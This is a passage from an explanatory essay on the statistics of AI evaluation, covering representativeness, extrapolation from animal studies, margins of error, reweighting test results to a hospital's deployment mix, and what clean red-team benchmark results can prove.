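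If so, their argument does not apply to most published claims about AI. "Model A makes harmful errors on 4.5% of requests" is a frequency, like the result of a poll. Rothman and colleagues wrote that representative samples lead to "particular statements about the world, not general statements about nature", and the hospital wants a particular statement. Their argument does apply to a claim such as "long conversations make Model A less accurate", which an evaluator can test on a deliberately unbalanced set of conversations.

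Even causal claims can be wrong when the sample is unusual. Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013), in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?*, discuss a large American study of volunteers in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes. They suspect the result is spurious. Alcohol raises blood pressure, which causes strokes, but the kind of heavy drinker who volunteers for a health study may also exercise, earn well and not smoke. A hospital that studies only logged requests could make a similar mistake. If nurses who get bad answers in Portuguese switch to English, the remaining Portuguese requests may come mostly from nurses whose questions the model handles well.

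Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, supported Rothman and colleagues but noted that the strength of an effect depends on how common its other contributing causes are, as Dupré had argued. They also objected to representative samples because a sample describes a population at one time and place, and so is always out of date. This objection is stronger for AI than for epidemiology. Human biology changes slowly, so a finding about smoking from the 1950s can still hold. A developer may replace a model within months, and its users and their tasks also change.

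### Standardised and varied mouse experiments

Animal researchers keep cages, handling and procedures uniform for much the same reason evaluators fix prompts. Less variation within an experiment makes it more sensitive, so it needs fewer animals. Researchers also expected uniform conditions to make results repeatable.

*Can animal data predict human outcome?* describes a well-known study in which Crabbe and colleagues ran the same behavioural tests on mice in three North American laboratories. They standardised everything they could think of. The mice came from one supplier on the same day, and the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves. The results still differed considerably between laboratories, and small genetic effects were especially sensitive to surroundings and handling.

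In 2009 Richter, Garner and Würbel proposed that standardisation was partly responsible for poor reproducibility in animal experiments. Each laboratory standardises on its own conditions, so it may very precisely measure an effect that holds only under those conditions. Using data from several laboratories, they regrouped the mice after the experiments so that some groups mixed animals from different conditions. They concluded that standardisation can produce spurious results, and that researchers can prevent this by varying conditions systematically.

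Richter and colleagues then tested the idea in a new experiment, reported in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011). Each of six laboratories ordered 64 female mice of two strains, 384 animals in all, and compared the strains on five behavioural tests. In one design, each laboratory kept conditions as uniform as it could. In the other, it varied the age of the mice and the objects in their cages. The varied design tended to make results more reproducible, but the effect was far too weak to overcome the large differences between laboratories, which age and cage objects apparently did not cause. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* reported more success from varying the time of testing.

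Standardisation sometimes works. *Measuring Behavior in the Home Cage* cites a comparison in which automated cages in Aberdeen and Utrecht recorded how much mice of different strains moved. The strains differed in the same way at both sites. Automation limits the mice's contact with experimenters, which is hard to standardise.

This history weakens the premise about noise more than the premise about repetition. Software resembles the automated cage, because another evaluator can download the same prompts and harness and run them almost unchanged. But she will also reproduce any accident of the original set-up. If a model happens to do well with one particular wording, everyone who repeats the test will get the same result. The Princeton researchers found that agents often fail when someone rewords a request, which suggests that such accidents are common. Exact repetition can confirm that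 the first evaluator reported the score correctly, but not that the result would hold with a different wording.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers often study one population because they can't study the one they care about. In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the resulting difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* sets it out roughly as follows.

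1. A result from a model population, such as rats, carries over to a target population, such as humans, only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the result.
2. To know that they are alike in those ways, a researcher seems to need to know how the cause works in the target.
3. If she knew that, she would not need the rats.

The hospital faces the same circular problem if it wants to know whether its results for short English questions carry over to Portuguese, because the direct way to find out is to test in Portuguese. Steel rejects the simplest solution, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Trott adds that this rule would make extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least.

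Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher breaks the process into stages and compares the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. If any earlier difference would show up at a late stage, she can save work by comparing the populations there, since a match is evidence that the earlier stages match too.

His main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but has not done so in mice. People who consume more of it get more cancer, but a trial to test whether it is the cause would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how rats, mice and humans metabolize it. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice made aflatoxin harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. Later stages, including DNA damage, also looked similar in rats and in human cells. The researchers therefore concluded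 that rats were the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole process in people.

A hospital could use the same method. Suppose it translates its short English questions into Portuguese, and Model A gets 2% of the originals and 15% of the translations wrong. Model A must then answer at least 13% of the pairs differently, because it got at least that many right in English and wrong in Portuguese. The hospital can find these disagreements before a pharmacist marks any answers. If the answers always agreed, language would probably not be a problem for such questions, though nurses may ask different things in Portuguese than in English.

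One objection is that the researcher must already know a good deal about the target to tell where important differences are likely to arise, so the method reduces the circularity without removing it. The comparison will also miss any difference that bypasses the late stage. Trott notes that the aflatoxin comparison used cells in living rats but human cells outside the body, which might account for some of the difference between them. He also doubts how far the method extends to the social sciences, where mechanisms are harder to identify and less stable. Ebrahim and Davey Smith are less hopeful even about biology, noting that many animal drug experiments have given wrong answers despite careful controls. The method is also hard to apply to language models, because researchers know much less about the stages of their processing than about metabolism in the liver.

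Steel also points out that an intervention can change the system a researcher studied, which is a problem even for representative samples. In a Malaysian village, an irrigation project allowed two rice harvests a year, and at first everyone gained. But the farmers then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer neighbours, and they cut back on the feasts and bonuses that had kept workers loyal. Similarly, a hospital may sample its nurses' questions before it installs an assistant, then find that the nurses ask harder questions and check fewer answers once they trust it.

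### What AI evaluators recommend

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that current evaluation is too far removed from use. They distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using the system. Benchmarks measure first-order effects, but to find out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, evaluators have to observe people at work. They write that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they can't account for how people interpret an answer and act on it.

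Even if the hospital measured Model A's 4.5% error rate perfectly on a representative sample of real requests, it would not know how many patients get a wrong dose, because nurses will catch some errors and miss others. *Reality Check* recommends field testing, in which people use a system in realistic conditions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

The US standards institute NIST has tried this combination in a pilot called ARIA (NIST, 2025). The pilot is not independent of *Reality Check*, since five people, including Schwartz and Chowdhury, wrote both the paper and NIST's plan for the pilot. ARIA tested applications on three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. It had three levels of testing. Model testing used a short, fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, testers tried to get the application to break its rules.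 In field testing, people used it for a plan or interest of their own.

Human annotators then scored the conversations for risk, from 0 to 10. NIST publishes example results for three applications, one for each task. Annotators scored five of the items at every level, and averaging those five gives a like-for-like comparison:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
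|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B, TV series | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task. But each application's score depended heavily on the level of testing. The travel application's risk score with fixed prompts was a third of its score in field testing, while the meal application's was more than twice its field score. The prompts probably explain much of this. There were only eight for meals, and they included requests to cook hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease and to make them "the more raw, the better". A fixed list of prompts makes a test uniform, but the test can still be far harder or easier than actual use.

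The field testers gave the TV application the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but a middling 5 out of 10 for being helpful, complete and satisfying. A check for spoilers alone would not have shown the weaker result.

ARIA's field testing still did not sample a deployment population. NIST assigned the tasks, and the testers knew they were in a test. The tasks also stood in for more serious ones. TV spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about private data from the spoiler results therefore faces the extrapolator's circle: they have to show that the two cases are similar enough without already knowing the results for private data.

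Realistic testing is also hard to score. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. Before calibration, they recorded 185 rule violations and 445 cases without one, and could not decide in 111 cases. The calibrated judgements included 49 violations and 218 cases without one. The violation rate among clear verdicts was therefore 29% before calibration and 18% after.

These difficulties are the best argument for standard benchmarks. Once someone has written the questions and the marking scheme, an evaluator can test every new model in the same way. *Reality Check* itself credits benchmarks with helping to drive major improvements in AI, and says that leaderboards make systems easier to compare. ARC-AGI-3 scores are reasonable evidence that Astra plays the benchmark's games better than Sol did. Judging whether either model would help a hospital requires other evidence, including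 how well tests on real requests have predicted later behaviour.

### Designed variation

An evaluator can also vary the conditions on purpose and test every model under the same set of conditions. She chooses factors that might matter, such as wording, language, conversation length and harness, and runs each model under many combinations of them. Other people can still repeat the test, and the models still face identical tasks.

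Testing with several wordings can make a comparison between models much more reliable. Suppose Model B's error rate is 1.5 points lower than Model A's on average across all wordings of a question, but the gap varies between wordings, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who picks one wording at random will wrongly conclude that Model A is safer about 23% of the time, even if she asks a very large number of questions. If she spreads those questions over ten randomly chosen wordings, the chance falls to about 1%.

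Varying test conditions by design also lets evaluators keep searching for mechanisms. Because Bousetouane tested each of three models in two contexts, he could estimate the effect of context for each model. If language and length are among the factors varied, an evaluator can also reweight the results to match any hospital's mix of languages and lengths.

The number of combinations grows as quickly as it did for Dupré's causes of disease, but testing a random selection is enough to estimate the average effect of each factor. Choosing factors that matter is harder. The six mouse laboratories varied age and cage objects, and most of the disagreement between them remained. An evaluator who varies only the wording of English questions will learn nothing about performance in Portuguese, and she may need to read a sample of real requests to find out that anyone writes in Portuguese.

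## Inferring a population rate from test results

The margin of error on a test score depends on what the evaluator wants the score to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two estimands, or quantities to be estimated. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on "all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark". Statisticians call that larger set a superpopulation and treat the benchmark's questions as a random sample from it.

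### Two margins of error for one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula for the superpopulation, and the formula for fixed questions follows from the same steps. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, the model attempts each one *K* times, and its chance of success on question *i* is pᵢ.

1. On a single attempt at question *i*, the score is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let W be the average of this over the questions. W measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question.
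2. The overall score averages *nK* attempts, so inconsistency contributes W/(*nK*) to its variance.
3. If the questions are fixed, nothing else varies. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(W/(*nK*)).
4. If the questions are a random sample, another sample might have been easier or harder. Let B be the variance of pᵢ across the superpopulation. Drawing *n* questions adds B/*n*, so the standard error for generalised accuracy is √(B/*n* + W/(*nK*)).

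Now take 200 questions and a model that always gets half of them right and the other half wrong. It is perfectly consistent, so W is 0 and its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. But B is 0.25, and √(0.25/200) is about 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the generalised accuracy is 50% plus or minus about 7 points. Other models can also score 50% on 200 questions, with different margins:

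| Chance of success on each question | Attempts per question | Margin, benchmark accuracy | Margin, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 1 | 0 points | 6.9 points |
| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 10 | 0 points | 6.9 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1 | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 10 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 50% on every question | 1 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
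| 50% on every question | 10 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

With one attempt per question, the margin for generalised accuracy is the same for all three models, because B and W add up to 0.25 when the average is 50%. A second attempt at each question is enough to estimate B and W separately. The results of two attempts at question i differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the share of questions with differing results is an estimate of W.

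Miller, who works at Anthropic, advises against removing the inconsistency by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. On true/false questions that the model answers in one token, a temperature of zero makes it always give its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. The evenly spread model in the table then becomes the model that is always right on half the questions. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the margin for generalised accuracy stays at 6.9 points however often the evaluator repeats the test.

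*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes cases where only the fixed questions matter. One is a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those questions. Another is a list of famous open problems, since solving them is worthwhile whether or not they are typical. For most benchmarks, the evaluator cares about an ability that goes beyond the particular questions.

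In Wang's example, model A gets 50 out of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52. The questions each model gets right are a random selection, and neither model ever changes its answers. B is certainly better on this benchmark. But either model's number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 from one sample of questions to another, so a lead of 2 is no reason to expect B to score higher on another 100 questions.

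Giving two models the same questions usually narrows the margin of error on the difference between them, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores. If Model A's and Model B's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the hospital could detect the difference between 4.5% and 3% with about 1,300 shared requests, instead of the 2,500 per model it needs with separate samples.

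### Mixed models and variance components

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (physics, chemistry and biology questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). NIST's *New Report*, a web post summarising the work, compares three ways of calculating the margins on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method divides the spread of the results by √*n*. Its intervals are much too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include the variation from sampling the questions. They are valid for generalised accuracy, but the evaluator can narrow them by running more attempts per question. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as in Wang's example.

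The narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy came from generalised linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple version is

log-odds that model *m* answers question *i* correctly = aₘ + bᵢ.

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here aₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of average difficulty, where bᵢ is 0, and a 27% chance on a harder one where bᵢ is −2. The abilities are "fixed effects", because the evaluator chose these 22 models and wants a figure for each. The question terms are "random effects", because the analyst treats them as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. The method is called "mixed" because it uses both kinds of effect. To get a model's generalised accuracy, the analyst averages its predicted chance of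 success over the whole distribution.

The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. If the real difficulties don't follow the assumed curve, the interval can be narrow but wrong, though NIST says mixed models also offer some ways to check these assumptions.

The question terms show that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST also compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of the models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logic task. For a more precise score, an evaluator would therefore do better to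 add new questions on the table task, while repeated attempts would help more on the logic task.

Splitting the variance in this way can also show that the questions are not the main source of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge the answers. On MMLU, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score. On AILuminate, differences between the three judges made up 44%, and all terms involving judges together made up 73%. Adding questions does not average out a judge's leniency, so an error bar that ignores the judges gets narrower as the test grows without becoming more accurate.

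The AILuminate analysis used only 36 prompts, and its three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ. But it shows that an evaluator can treat more than the questions as a sample. Messing treats the questions and prompt wordings as random, and the choice of model and the temperature as fixed. Each random term adds another population to the claim, such as all the wordings someone might reasonably have used.

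### Questions like these are not requests in use

Generalised accuracy covers more than benchmark accuracy, but it is still not a rate for the deployment population. Miller calls the superpopulation "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Someone wrote or collected the benchmark's questions rather than drawing them from this superpopulation, which is whatever the same process would have gone on to produce. In its summary, Anthropic claims only that the conclusions should hold for a new test whose questions have the same distribution of difficulty, which amounts to the next edition of the same benchmark.

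In the dosing example, a test of short English questions correctly estimates Model A's generalised accuracy at about 98%, but only 95.5% of its answers in the hospital's use are free of harmful errors.

Defining which new questions count as "similar" to GPQA-Diamond also requires choosing the proportion of each subject. Chemistry is harder than physics for these models, so a superpopulation with more chemistry would give every one of them a lower generalised accuracy. The usual choice is the benchmark's own mix of subjects, which reflects how its writers put it together.

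### Reweighting to a deployment mix

An evaluator who has tested every stratum can weight the error rates by their shares of actual use, as in the dosing example. If stratum *h* makes up a share wₕ of use, and the model's error rate on the nₕ questions tested there is rₕ, the weighted average Σ wₕ rₕ has a

standard error = √(Σ wₕ² rₕ(1 − rₕ)/nₕ).

With 300 checked answers in each stratum, the margin of error on Model A's overall rate is 1.3 points in the original mix and 1.9 points after the clinics open abroad. It grows because other languages, where the error rate is least certain, then get more weight.

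The same arithmetic can correct for changes in a test set's mix of questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark questions in different writing styles. Some rewrites fail, and if they fail more often for hard questions, the remaining set has too many easy ones. The procedure corrects this by grouping questions by how well a set of models did on the originals, then weighting each group by its share of the original benchmark. If half of the originals were easy but 70% of the successful rewrites are, a model that scores 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones gets 78% before the correction and 70% after it. The correction restores the benchmark's original mix but doesn't estimate how well the model would perform in actual use.

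Reweighting test results to estimate a rate in the deployment population requires two assumptions that link the test to that population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states both for predictive models in general.

**Coverage.** Every stratum that occurs in use must also occur in the test. Each tested request is weighted by its stratum's share of use divided by that stratum's share of the test, and a stratum missing from the test has no results to weight. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which predicts a language model's score on one set of prompts from its results on another, needs the same assumption to keep the weights finite.

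If the hospital tests Model A only on short English questions, it knows the error rate for 60% of its requests. Those requests contribute 0.60 × 2% = 1.2% to the overall rate. The error rate on the other 40% could be from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between 1.2% and 41.2%. For Model B, the same test gives a range of 1.8% to 41.8%. The two ranges are almost identical because their width comes from the 40% of requests that nobody tested. Testing long conversations as well would narrow Model A's range to between 3% and 13%.

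The hospital could instead assume that Model A gets no more than 20% wrong on any kind of request, including those in the untested strata. The upper limit would then fall from 41.2% to 9.2%, but most of that 9.2% would come from the assumption rather than the test.

Thin coverage causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 tested requests are in other languages, and the evaluator reweights them to 40% of use. Each then counts forty times as much as before, and that stratum alone gives the overall rate a standard error of about 4.5 points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) argues that estimates from logs are poor when the logs rarely include the relevant cases, even if results carry over from one population to another.

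The error rate within each stratum must be the same in use as in the test, which statisticians call the covariate-shift assumption. The deployment-weighted scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) rely on this assumption, because they change the mix of question profiles but keep the model's results for each profile fixed.

Reweighting can fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the original hospital's requests in other languages were all in Portuguese, with an error rate of 15%, but three quarters of them are in Polish once the clinics open, and Model A gets 25% of the Polish requests wrong. The stratum's error rate is then 22.5%, and the overall rate is 11.4%. The reweighted estimate was 8.4%, because reweighting changed only the share of the "other languages" stratum and kept its error rate at 15%, which is valid only if the mix of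 requests within the stratum stays the same.

Splitting that stratum into Portuguese and Polish would fix the prediction only if the hospital had already tested Model A in Polish. Finer strata make it more plausible that rates are stable within each one, but harder to test every stratum, which is the same difficulty the nurse had with narrow classes. The hospital can check a small sample from the new clinics before it trusts the reweighted figure.

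### When a test finds no harm

The usual formula gives misleading results when errors are rare. If a model produces no harmful answers in 520 prompts, the estimated rate is 0. The standard error is then also 0, because 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that 520 prompts are enough to prove the model never produces a harmful answer. In *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue more generally that intervals based on the bell curve are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

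We can get a better bound by ruling out harm rates that would make a test with no observed harm unlikely. Suppose the prompts are drawn independently from one population in which the model does harm at rate p.

1. The chance that a single prompt produces no harm is 1 − p, so the chance that *n* prompts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
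3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/*n*.

When a test of n prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 3/520, or 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

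*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 harmful requests. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security firm. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur notes, and readers can check it.

A bound of 0.57% is not very reassuring for a widely used system. If a service answers a million requests a day, a harm rate just under the bound would mean about 5,700 harmful answers daily. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a thousand harmful answers a day, yet the chance of a clean result on AdvBench would be 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, the largest of which had 2,100. At a true rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites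 had at least that many.

Kaur also works out how strongly a clean result should favour one harm rate over another. Suppose the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The chance of 520 clean prompts is 0.99⁵²⁰ in the first case and 0.995⁵²⁰ in the second, so a clean result favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless for very rare harms, as critics say, but not for common ones.

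That conclusion is sound, but one comparison in the preprint is easy to misread. The preprint states that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is true only because, at that rate, both results are evidence for a lower rate. In 520 answers, a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful ones and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three, so finding just one also favours the lower rate, by almost 7 to 1.

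For rare harms, a better search can achieve more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a campaign by skilled testers can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. To match that, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts if it had to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% to illustrate the method, and real figures would have to come from running the same campaign on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. A hundred prompts count as only one trial if the tester chooses each based on the last answer.

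### Prompts that come in families

The rule of three assumes independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the later versions provide less new information.

The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The result is the effective sample size. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 274. The rule of three would then give a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

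Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean result. The preprint instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies between families. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%. In the extreme case where all ten versions always get the same result, the test effectively has only 52 independent prompts, and the bound is 5.6%.

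Clustering also affects the standard errors of ordinary accuracy scores. Miller compared standard errors that allow for related questions with ones that don't, using Anthropic models. On DROP, where several questions concern the same passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only 10%. Mixed models can also account for clustering by including a term for each family of related questions, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) does for maths questions that come from shared templates.

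Several responses to one prompt also form a family. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, however, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts counted because at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. In the reporting template, Kaur therefore asks for the unit of analysis and the correlation as well as the count.

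### From a clean test to safe use

Even a very large test with no harmful answers bounds the rate of harmful answers only for the population the prompts came from. Kaur shows this with an extreme case. Suppose all of a model's harmful answers occur on one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test but nearly all of use. The model will almost certainly pass the test, yet nearly every answer it gives in use could be harmful. The test result can rule this out only when combined with an assumption that links the two populations.

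A modest assumption can be enough to bound the harm rate in use. Suppose that no kind of request is more than M times as common in use as in the test, and that each kind has the same harm rate in both. Each kind then contributes at most M times as much harm in use as in the test, so the overall rate in use is at most M times the test rate. If a hospital divides 520 prompts equally between its three strata, the largest ratio is for short English questions, which are 60% of use and a third of the test. M is therefore 1.8, and if no prompt produces harm, the upper bound for the hospital's own mix is about 1.0%. If all 520 prompts are short English questions, no finite M exists, because the other kinds of request are untested. The hospital can still use the fact that short English questions are 60% of its requests, but the upper bound is then 40.3%.

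Few developers publish what is needed to calculate M for a public benchmark. Kaur tried to measure the gap indirectly by comparing the text of two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, one based on which words and word pairs appear and the other on a small neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar values. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Their average similarity was 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries by the first measure, and 0.19 and 0.055 by the second.

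This is weaker evidence than it may look, because the prompts in almost any collection on one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad sample of conversation. Kaur also calculated distances between whole collections. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so by this measure AdvBench is no better a guide to HarmBench than to ordinary chat.

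The preprint acknowledges that the queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M are ordinary use, not attack traffic. An attack benchmark should differ from requests for recipes and homework help, and it could still be close to what real attackers send, which is the population that matters for a claim about misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

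Text distance also doesn't measure differences in harm rates. Portuguese questions look very different from their English originals, but only one of the hospital's two models, Model A, makes more errors on them. To find out whether a difference in text matters for a given model, someone has to mark its answers to at least some real requests.

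## How to draw the boundaries of a deployment population

Before a pharmacist can mark a sample of real requests, someone has to decide what counts as one case, which products, languages and users to include, how long a period to cover, and which runs to leave out. These choices define the population, and each can change a published rate a great deal even when the model stays the same.

### Responses, conversations and users

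Suppose 50 nurses each have four conversations with Model B in a month, and Model B gives five answers in each conversation. Of the 1,000 answers in these 200 conversations, 30 (3%) contain a harmful error. If those 30 answers are in 30 different conversations, 15% of conversations contain a harmful error. If they are all the answers from six conversations, 3% do. The share of nurses who received a harmful error could be between 4% (two nurses) and 60% (30 nurses).

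A pharmacist who checks answers one at a time needs the error rate per answer. The conversation is a better unit if an early mistake carries over into later answers, and the user is a better unit if the hospital wants to know how many of its staff have had bad advice. When several answers must all be right, as when a nurse looks up five drugs for one patient, the unit is the whole task. If its errors are independent, Model B completes this task correctly 86% of the time.

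The unit also affects how much weight each person gets. Suppose instead that ten of the nurses send 80 requests each and get errors on 2% of them, because they have learnt how to word a question. The other forty send five each and get errors on 7%. That is still 30 errors in 1,000 requests, or 3%, but the average of the nurses' own error rates is 6%. The rate per request is lower because it mostly reflects the ten heavy users, who send 800 of the requests.

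### Products, languages and periods

The same model usually reaches people through several products. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer begins by defining everything it proposes to deploy, including the ordinary software around the models and the people who review flagged outputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next. A misbehaviour rate measured in the first stage comes from a model with no live internet access, so it may not hold for the other two.

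In the dosing example, suppose the hospital's app has a filter that catches half of Model A's harmful errors, which lowers the rate in the original mix from 4.5% to 2.25%. But the staff send a fifth of their questions, in the same mix, to Model A through an unfiltered public chatbot on their phones. The rate over all their questions is then 0.8 × 2.25% + 0.2 × 4.5% = 2.7%. The app's supplier would quote 2.25% because it counts only questions sent through the app, but the hospital has to deal with errors from the chatbot too, so its rate is 2.7%.

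Leaving out a language can change the measured rate a lot, even if few people use it. Without the filter, dropping the 10% of requests in other languages lowers Model A's rate from 4.5% to 3.3%, which makes it look almost as safe as Model B. The sampling frame can also exclude requests before sampling, as it does in OpenAI's samples of its own traffic.

The period matters because use changes. Suppose the clinics abroad open halfway through the year and the number of requests doubles. Model A's error rate is 4.5% for the first half of the year, 8.4% for the second half and 7.1% for the whole year.

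Clymer and colleagues call the period a deployment window, and they want the developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe within it is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The length of the window is part of the safety claim because a 0.1% monthly risk, if constant and independent from month to month, comes to about 1.2% over a year. They therefore say that extending the window should require a new assessment, as renewing a certificate does in other industries.

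### The same advice for different users

An answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another who asks the same question. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much this affects safety scores. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without the user's profile and once with it.

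Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer was to eat less than the body burns and weigh oneself once or twice a week, which is ordinary advice for most people. The user in the profile was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, for whom this advice could trigger a relapse. A recommendation that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional appeared only at the end of the answer.

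A population's average score also depends on its mix of users. If 80% of the people asking for health advice have low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high, the average is 5.0, the same as the score without a profile. If the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, as they might be for an assistant at a debt or addiction charity, the average is 3.8.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring instructions. When given a profile, o3 could score one point lower than its other rules implied for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. This allowance could explain up to half of the two-point drop for the most vulnerable group. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against human experts, and they wrote only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme. The effect's direction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

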